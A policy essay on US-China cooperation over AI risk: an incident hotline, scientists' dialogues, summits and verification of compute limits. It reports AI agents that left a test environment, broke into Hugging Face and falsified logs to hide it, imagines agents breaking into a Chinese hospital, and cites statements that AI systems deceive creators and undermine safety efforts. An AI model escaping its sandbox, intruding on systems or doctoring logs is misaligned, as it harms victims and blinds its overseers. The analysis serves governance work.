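In June 2024, Ruhl suggested in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that the two countries learn from the Cold War. Before 1963, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages home by giving them to a telegraph runner. The ambassador later recalled praying that the runner would not stop to chat with a girl, according to the extract in Homeland Security News Wire. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link, which their leaders used during the Six Day War of 1967 and later crises. In a second agreement, in 1971, each promised to use the link to warn the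 other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

The United States and China have had lines for decades, but Chinese officials have often not answered:

- **May 1999.** American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. The two presidents had had a hotline since 1998, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.
- **April 2001.** An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent about 12 hours trying to reach a Chinese official who could discuss it.
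- **August 2022.** Beijing cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.
- **February 2023.** The United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two defence ministries had set up a phone line in 2008.

Better equipment would not have solved the problem in any of these cases. Chinese officials may need the leadership to settle a position before they can speak, and Beijing also withholds contact to show displeasure. Some in China compare crisis hotlines to seat belts for a speeding driver, because the hotlines could let American forces operate near China with less fear of the consequences.

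Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose holding regular meetings alongside the channel. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Officials who had met to discuss small AI incidents would know whom to call about a large one. This approach has limits, since the maritime talks were among those Beijing cancelled in 2022 and resumed only in 2024.

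The governments are keeping the channel for AI incidents separate from military communication. ABC News reports that in September 2026 they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The separation should help, because Beijing could break off military contact over Taiwan without closing the AI channel.

### The parts of an incident channel

The September agreement contains one sentence about the incident channel. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren favour a simple but formal system for notices, which they call relatively achievable.

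Washington originally proposed a warning channel for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on which incidents would prompt a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one whenever an AI agent gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

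Triolo's trigger could produce many trivial messages, while Chan's might produce a message only after patients had suffered. Two levels of reporting would work better. An agent that its operator could not stop, or that had entered a hospital, a power company or a military network, would require an urgent message. Lesser intrusions could go into a monthly report, which would also keep the line in regular use.

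Triolo notes that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents to them. China has such a requirement, but its guideline deals mainly with prohibited content and data leaks. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but a federal official in Washington needs the information within hours. Triolo also wants technical staff for the warning channel, perhaps from existing safety institutes. CAISI could supply them in Washington, and China's cyber emergency centre might do so in Beijing. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes that the message reach both leaders quickly if an incident involves nuclear command systems.

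According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a message on the hotline could warn of a rogue AI anywhere in the world or explain that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. The receiver would need to know when the incident began, which systems it affected, how to recognise the agent's traffic and whether the operator could stop the agent. The receiver would not need the model itself or an account of how the agent escaped. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on protecting sensitive information.

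The governments have published no plan for how the receiver of a warning would know it is genuine. The usual method is a digital signature. Each side keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key in person. The sender's computer uses the secret key to produce a code for each message, and the receiver uses the public key to check that the code fits. If anyone has changed the message, the check will fail. The keys should stay on machines with no internet connection, since an agent that could break into a company might also try to steal them. A duty officer could then confirm the message by phone, but the call should not replace the signature because software can now imitate voices.

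The side that receives a warning should confirm receipt within minutes, pass the details to whoever runs the affected systems, and say whether it has seen the agent elsewhere. It should also delay any retaliation while the two sides compare records, unless the attack is still causing serious harm.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing several hundred agents over a weekend. Some leave the test environment and break into a hospital group in China, forcing it to switch to paper records. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a similar break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide it. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal.

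The victim of an incident may learn of it before the country that is supposed to send the warning. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the channel carried only warnings from the country where an incident began, then after a similar attack on China, Beijing could wait four days for a warning while its investigators traced the attack to American servers. The channel should therefore also let the victim's government describe what it has seen and ask whether the other government recognises it. Washington could then ask the few companies capable of running such a test and reply the same day.

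The reply also has to be believable. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A signature proves who sent a message, but a government attacking deliberately could sign a message claiming an accident.

Suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Let *a* be the chance that Washington would send a particular message after an accident, and *b* the chance that it would send the same message after an attack. Once Beijing receives that message, the chance that the incident was an attack becomes *b*/(*a* + *b*). The figures below are invented.

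| What Beijing receives | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim that it was an accident | 80% | 60% | 43% |
| The claim and the means to stop the agents | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| No means to stop them, though the channel exists for this | 20% | 90% | 82% |

A bare claim that an incident was an accident barely changes Beijing's mind, because an attacker would say the same. Sharing the agents' server addresses and accounts is much more convincing, since disclosing them would ruin a real attack. The channel also creates a risk. Once Beijing expects to hear about accidents, silence looks hostile, even if the company has not noticed the incident. A quick reply of "we are still checking" would help prevent that misreading.

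The first reply will probably contain mistakes, particularly if the agents have changed the logs. Officials should distinguish what they know from what they suspect, and they should be free to correct the reply without the other side treating the correction as proof that they lied.

The same procedure would be harder to use in reverse. In October 2026 security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged unintended web browsing but found no sign of deliberate targeting, and said the activity came from tests of other developers' models, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). So the company running an agent may not have made its model. The government of the country where the operator is should be responsible for a message, because the operator can stop the agent. If someone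 in a third country is running a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing may know no more than Washington.

### Why a state might stay silent

A government that reports an incident admits that one of its companies lost control of its AI. The rival could use the admission to argue for sanctions or to warn customers away, as American officials already do with Chinese models. Chan told Khaleej Times that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" because they already struggle to win trust abroad. A report could also reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and a victim that describes an intrusion shows the other side what its defences can detect.

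In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expects Beijing to become secretive after a serious incident, judging by its handling of COVID-19. The comparison is reasonable, but a government can hope to contain both an epidemic that begins at home and the news of it, whereas Beijing cannot suppress the evidence that an AI agent leaves inside an American network.

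Some people in China may also think the channel is mainly for American accidents. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American developers, and suggested that China might need to speed up to "feel the risks". The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) rejects that conclusion and cites a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warning that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. Chinese officials who accepted Xu's view would have little reason to prepare their own messages.

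A government benefits from reporting an incident when the harm from reporting is less than the expected harm from trying to hide it. If a report would cause a government 2 units of embarrassment and exposure would cause 5, it should report when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 40%. If the governments agreed to keep reports confidential and not to use them to justify sanctions, the harm from reporting might fall to 1 unit and the threshold to 20%. Independent researchers who trace stray AI agents also strengthen the incentive to report by making exposure more likely.

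Companies need a similar incentive, because a government cannot pass on information that companies conceal from it. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. AI regulators could treat prompt reports the same way and punish concealment heavily. The Korea Times article also proposes letting companies and researchers in the two countries share safety information directly. That could be faster than going through two governments, but American companies might hesitate to contact a Chinese competitor without legal protection.

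None of these incentives would make a government report an agent it had sent on purpose. A state that was spying with AI might also keep quiet about an accident, for fear an investigation would uncover the spying. The two governments could leave espionage out of the channel and still promise to report any agent they could no longer stop, whatever its original task.

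## Unofficial dialogues, joint science and multilateral forums

Scientists from the United States and China have met to discuss AI risk more often than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings, brought them together five times between October 2023 and April 2026. Over the same period the two governments held one official session on AI, in Geneva. But the scientists' agreements reduce the major risks only if officials or companies act on them.

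### How a Track II dialogue works

A university, think tank or charity usually organises a Track II dialogue, choosing the subject and inviting people by name. Four computer scientists started IDAIS: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The non-profit Safe AI Forum now runs the meetings with local partners, and also invites company staff and former officials such as Fu Ying, once a Chinese vice foreign minister. Everyone signs the statements in their own name, so an Anthropic researcher could sign two of them without committing the company.

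Many Track II meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a July 2025 workshop in Shanghai, held under the rule, where people from several continents discussed early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The rule protects a Chinese adviser who wants to try out an idea that Beijing has not approved, and an American who might face political attacks at home for attending.

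Agreeing on a text takes two or three days. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the September 2024 meeting in Venice. On the first day, the scientists discussed early warning thresholds, safety institutes and verification, and they turned those discussions into a statement. On the second day, they presented it to policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists also presented their statement on the second day, to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

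The organisers publish the signed statement in English and Chinese. Outsiders do not see the drafts, so they cannot tell who objected to what, or how much the group weakened the wording to get everyone's signature.

### What the scientists signed

| Meeting | Main danger | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Terrorists who misuse AI, and AI that escapes human control | Compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, immediate shutdown of AI that crosses a red line, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
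| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe from AI that people cannot control or that attackers use | No AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks undue power, deceives its creators, helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carries out cyber attacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Risks from artificial general intelligence that cross borders | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
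| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Safety guarantees from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by groups and individuals using AI | Legally binding thresholds for testing and delaying models, compulsory screening of DNA orders, filters for dangerous biology in training data |

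The red lines from Beijing are the best-known part of the series. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* includes one against AI that would "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The signatories did not define "substantially", and a tester cannot apply the rule without a number such as the 15-point uplift threshold in the biological example. The Ditchley signatories wanted developers to prove to regulators, before release and even during training, that a model would not cross such a line, which nobody can yet do for the most advanced models.

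In 2023 the scientists described loss of control mostly as a future danger. By 2025 they were writing that some existing systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' safety efforts. In London they turned to attackers outside government, a danger that both countries can discuss without accusing each other. They predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyber abilities of states within a year. They also wrote that leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, had a special responsibility to coordinate.

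The official English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ in places. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes both. In the English text, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while in the Chinese text it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English text also defines a "non-state actor" as an individual, criminal group or other non-governmental body, while the Chinese text defines it as anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A hacking company secretly hired by a government could therefore count under the English definition but not the Chinese one. This discrepancy does little harm in a scientists' appeal, but in an agreement between governments it could decide whether an attack was covered.

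### The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. Its first leaders were Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Its members are mostly former officials, retired officers and security specialists, and they have spent much of their time on military AI. They have published essays and a glossary that compares the two countries' definitions of AI terms, but unlike IDAIS, they have not issued a series of joint appeals.

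The computer scientists in IDAIS can explain why a model might deceive its operators, but the Brookings-Tsinghua group is better placed to work on misread signals and rules for commanders, because former officers know how a headquarters would react if an AI system fired by mistake. The group's discussions are private, which may also help former officials speak frankly. But outsiders have less to judge the group by, because they usually cannot compare a closed discussion with later policy as they can an IDAIS statement.

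This dialogue may have helped Beijing understand what Washington was asking for in the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that it did more, although its participants knew the subject and the officials involved. In the known history of the American proposal, the work was done by an official commission and White House staff.

### Joint papers

Researchers who write a paper together have to share methods and results, so co-authorship is a better sign of working contact than signing the same document. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2022, which found that Americans and Chinese wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Gabbott also says the number had fallen as tension grew. Stanford's next edition instead found that joint papers rose by 2.1% from 2020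 to 2021, the smallest increase since 2010, and were still about four times as common as in 2010. Those figures stop before the American chip controls of October 2022, so they are weak evidence about the present.

Few of these papers are about safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted roughly 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. About 40% had an American author and 12% a Chinese one, so at most about 3,600 could have had both, and the real number was probably far lower. Nobody seems to publish a regular count of joint safety papers, so nobody can say with confidence whether they are becoming more or less common. A research funder could pay for such a count cheaply.

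### Joint reports and company promises

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They then commissioned the largest joint review of the science, a regular report chaired by Bengio. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The experts had the final say over the content.

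That independence became important in February 2026. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a personal newsletter, reports that China backed the report's new edition and the United States refused to. American officials can ignore the report, but American scientists still contributed to it.

The Singapore Consensus used the same evidence to draw up a list of research priorities, first in 2025 and again in 2026. Five of the 14 people on the 2026 steering committee run or belong to Chinese institutions or Concordia AI. Casper and Mindermann list contributors from ByteDance, Ant Group and a research institute under China's industry ministry, alongside people from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They also list staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but nobody from CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government. CAISI apparently did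 not take part, although American companies and universities did.

The 2026 edition came with a companion report that sets out ten principles for AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, making it possible to interrupt, and giving it an identity that others can trace. A traceable identity would help two governments work out whose agent had broken into a hospital's computers. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the evidence for the principles varies, and that researchers know least about systems of many agents.

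Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, the level of risk they would not accept. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Zhipu AI was the only mainland Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, and it does not seem to have published its thresholds by the deadline. Chinese and foreign researchers can still hold the company to its promise.

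### What each country did at the summits and the United Nations

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Signed the declaration |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Signed the government statements | Did not sign them, though Zhipu AI joined the company commitments |
| International network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founding member and host of the launch | Not a member |
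| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused to sign the final statement | Signed it |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed the declaration |
| UN scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Voted against appointing its members | Voted in favour |
| UN global dialogue on AI, July 2026 | Sent a White House adviser at working level | Took part and wants the UN to have the main role |
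| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not a founding member | Proposed it, signed and hosts its headquarters |

Both countries endorsed the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi, which contain no binding duties. After Bletchley, the most detailed work on safety moved into a smaller group. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the United States and ten other signatories, most of them American allies. Six months later the same group, with Kenya but without Germany and Italy as separate members, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). China had no equivalent institute until 2025, so its absence at the start does not prove that anyone excluded it. But the members got used to comparing tests without China, which makes most of the leading open-weight models.

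In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American position changed in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", which Siddiqui and colleagues treat as the clearest break with the Biden years. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios endorsed a declaration for the United States but rejected any global governance of AI.

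The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel, with the United States voting against. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the evidence.

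In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments as a group ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suits Beijing, which has made such help central to its AI diplomacy. It also makes a UN meeting an awkward place to negotiate limits on the most advanced models, since most of the governments present want more AI. The current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

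### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the organisation will promote cooperation and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". No published rule requires members to test or restrict models.

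Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as independent and outside the UN system. That is hard to reconcile with Beijing's claim that the UN should have the main role. The organisation and the UN may still work together, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But Beijing will have far more influence over a body in Shanghai than over the General Assembly.

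Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants called the organisation more of an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. The participants also complained that it had few African members, though ten of its 29 members are African. Their main point holds for now, since the organisation has offered little beyond a treaty and a headquarters. It could become useful for safety if it helped members that lack their own testing bodies check open-weight models.

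The United States has a group too, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It had 24 signatories by June 2026 and deals mainly with supplies of chips and minerals. Some of the same participants worried that the two groups would push other countries to take sides. Kazakhstan joined both within a month, so at least one government does not feel it has to choose.

### Whether the same people keep agreeing with each other

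Critics of unofficial meetings say that the meetings attract people who already agree, and that they change nothing. The lists of participants give some support to the first criticism. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement in 2025, 21 had signed an earlier one. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee had also signed at least one IDAIS statement.

Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, argues that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their concerns. He says Chinese companies think rapidly self-improving AI is a long way off, partly because they lack computing power, and officials worry more about political and social stability. He asks why they would agree to slow down for a crisis they do not expect. If he is right, the statements that scientists sign in Shanghai may be a poor guide to what Chinese ministers will accept.

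At least one senior Chinese scientist outside this circle has also expressed worry about loss of control. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, had signed none of the IDAIS statements. Concordia AI reports that in a public speech that July, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He is one adviser, and his speech did not set government policy.

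The second half of the criticism is harder to test, because an idea can reach officials by several routes. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, claims that Track II statements have informed official negotiations but describes no examples. The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the red lines, though this may have been politeness. Five cases show more clearly what the dialogues can and cannot do.

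Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later his company joined the Seoul commitments. The Beijing dialogue may have prepared him to make the Seoul commitments, but ByteDance's head of research also signed the red lines, and ByteDance made no commitment in Seoul.

**A Chinese risk framework.** In July 2025 the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for developers with red lines on cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. Four of the five red lines in the Beijing statement closely match lines in the framework. Researchers from the lab had signed the Venice statement, and the lab later tested 18 models against early warning signs and red lines. This is the most concrete result so far, because the lab turned broad bans into tests. However,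 American companies had published similar thresholds since 2023, so the lab had other examples to copy. The World Economic Forum (2025) also cites the Beijing statement in its own proposal for red lines, but both documents are unofficial.

The idea of an incident channel moved from unofficial papers into official text. In Venice, the scientists asked for emergency agreements between countries. The Shanghai workshop of July 2025 dealt with crisis coordination, and its hosts included the Tsinghua centre whose deputy director later warned that one country could mistake a malfunction for an attack. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 probably persuaded more officials than any workshop, but because of the earlier work they did not have to start from nothing.

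**Xi's speech on loss of control.** Xi Jinping spoke of the danger of losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, analysts call this his first known mention of that risk but doubt that he meant what AI safety researchers mean. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had used human control in a wider sense that included people keeping their own judgment and power. Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, and ETV Bharat reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman was using the same terms by September. Officials can safely repeat a phrase once the leader has used it. It is impossible to say whether a scientist gave him the phrase.

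No leading developer has publicly accepted the Ditchley signatories' proposal to spend at least a third of research budgets on safety. That commitment would have cost a company money immediately and might have made it fall behind rivals, whereas a risk framework or a phone line costs little.

So the meetings do have some effect, but the ideas that have spread are mostly ones that were easy to adopt or that officials already had a reason to want. The same is true of official talks. The dialogues also kept scientists from both countries in contact in 2025, when the two governments held no AI dialogue. The scientists met in Shanghai that July, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed their statement, saw a member of the Politburo and a vice minister of science. Gabbott quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh comparing the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists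 kept talking throughout the Cold War while their governments had little trust in each other.

Informal contact is easy to damage. In September 2026, Chinese think tanks and companies held informal talks with American counterparts before the Washington summit. Participants told the Financial Times that both sides feared AI that people could not control. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose institute took part, said that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with Americans, but that Dario Amodei's essay had left them worried and disappointed because it tied a slowdown to keeping China behind (Olcott, Leahy et al., 2026).

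Organisers could invite more people who work on standards and testing. Two of the first-time signatories in Shanghai work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which also collects Chinese companies' safety commitments. They can put an idea into a standard without first persuading a minister. Nobody from CAISI signed any of the first four statements. If one of its testers helped draft the next one, the result might be more modest but easier to use. However, the tester would need permission from Washington, and the meeting would become partly official, which diplomats call Track 1.5. It would then lose some of the freedom that makes these dialogues useful.

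## Agreements that do not depend on trust

When scientists from both countries met in Venice in 2024, they asked for research on verification, or ways of checking the other side's claims about its AI. Promises of restraint can leave both countries better off, but neither will keep its promise for long if it suspects the other is cheating.

If the two governments agreed to limit dangerous AI development, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other has and where they are, how large its training runs are, and what tests its developers do before a release. These facts get harder to check in that order. An inspector can count chips, but has to work out the size of a training run from records or measurements. Test results depend on how hard the testers tried, and no outsider can directly observe how dangerous a model is.

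Fujimoto and Benz contrast this last problem with ordinary arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and researchers who study how models work internally cannot yet produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

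### The main methods

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan, a draft treaty that uses all the methods in this table. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

| Method | What it shows | Secrets it exposes | Maturity |
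|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and inspection | How many AI chips a country has declared, and where | The size and location of data centres, including government ones | Inspectors have long counted weapons this way, but not AI chips |
| Records of computing use | How large a declared training run was, and which techniques it used | Training code and data, if inspectors can examine them | Developers keep records, but governments have no agreed way to check them |
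| Hardware-based attestation | What kind of work a chip is doing, and perhaps where | Little, if the chip reports only totals | Early research |
| Intelligence gathering | Large undeclared sites, and sometimes secret projects | How the watching country learned something, if it shares the finding | In use for decades |

A register would list the type, number, location and serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster. Inspectors would count the chips on site and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) extends the checks back to the factory, where inspectors and cameras would confirm how many chips the plant can make. Companies would then document every later transfer. The system works because only a few companies make the chips. The checks would also show American officials how well China's chip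 industry is coping with export controls, which Beijing has good reason to hide.

Records of computing use would show what the declared chips had done. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would hand over its code, data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. They would examine sensitive data under supervision and could not take any of it away.

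Inspectors could check a developer's training records against saved copies of the model. They would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether each led to the next saved copy. If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. If every check passed, the inspectors would have good evidence that the developer had described the run accurately. The checks would not reveal undeclared runs, so the records are useful only with a reliable chip register.

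Hardware-based attestation would need fewer inspectors. A chip containing a secret key could sign a report on what software it had run, much as a government would sign a message on the incident channel. Inspectors could then check thousands of chips without reading any training data. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government, so their draft relies on inspectors being present until more secure chips exist. American companies also design most of the best chips, so Chinese officials would want proof that a chip reporting to inspectors was not also sending information to Washington.

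Intelligence agencies can look for what the other side has not declared. In several Cold War treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar equipment. Agencies can also interview people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most powerful AI, and a data centre also needs technicians and suppliers. American whistleblowers have more legal protection and a freer press than Chinese ones, so Beijing would probably learn more from interviews than Washington would.

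Several unreliable ways of finding a hidden site can be fairly reliable together. Suppose that satellites have a 40% chance of finding it, sales records 50% and informants 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance of discovery is 79%. These figures are invented, and real methods may fail together, for example when a government takes great care to hide one project.

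### Whether a hidden training run would be noticed

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

The time a run takes is its number of calculations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that the developer achieves. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, can do about 989 trillion calculations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the limit in

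10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 2 million seconds, or 23 days.

The table repeats this calculation for other sites and for 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which China's draft export controls would require a licence. The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' ratings of satellites and aircraft.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Power for the chips alone | Visible from above? |
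|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 70 megawatts | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months | 7 megawatts | Yes |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years | 0.7 megawatts | Perhaps |
| 100 | 8 months | 64 years | 0.07 megawatts | No |

A site with 100,000 chips would be very hard to hide. It needs large power lines and gives off a lot of heat, and its chips alone would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. So a developer trying to finish a secret run of 10²⁶ calculations within a month would probably be discovered.

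A site with only 1,000 chips would be harder to detect. The chips would cost about $31 million. Satellites might miss the building, and Scher and colleagues do not expect monitoring of electricity use to help at this size. They have more confidence in sales records and inspections. But they also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred such sites. A hidden run just above 10²⁴ calculations could therefore go unnoticed for 23 days unless inspectors already had a reason to look.

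Scher and colleagues allow for this in their timetable. Clusters of 1,000 chips would be registered by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, in each case shortly before the chips could finish a banned run at full speed. The treaty's main text gives 120 days for all of them. Sets of chips with less computing power than 16 H100s could stay outside the system, because they would need two years at full speed to reach the limit.

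The limit would also become less effective over time as training methods improve. Each year, developers have needed only about a third as many calculations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If that continued, about 37 chips could do in three years' time what 1,000 do today, and a year later fewer than 16 would be enough. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, which is its most intrusive rule. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find out what scientists are working on as well as count chips.

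The two governments could verify a limit of 10²⁶ calculations largely through overhead surveillance, but that limit would permit much more powerful AI than a limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting calculations because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Lessons from nuclear verification

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent for rivals who want to develop a verification method together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion and did not ratify it. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each side could compare its method with the other's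 on the same explosion. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

American and Chinese scientists could try something similar with a small model, public data and old chips. Each country would train the model in its own data centre while visitors from the other estimated the size of the training run. Neither country would reveal much, and both would learn how far their estimates differed.

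But the experiment covered only announced explosions at known sites, so it did not show that either side could detect a secret one. A training run also leaves few traces outside the building, whereas an explosion shakes the ground far beyond the test site. The two governments took 14 years to get from signing an agreement to running the experiment. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, already cannot keep up with AI.

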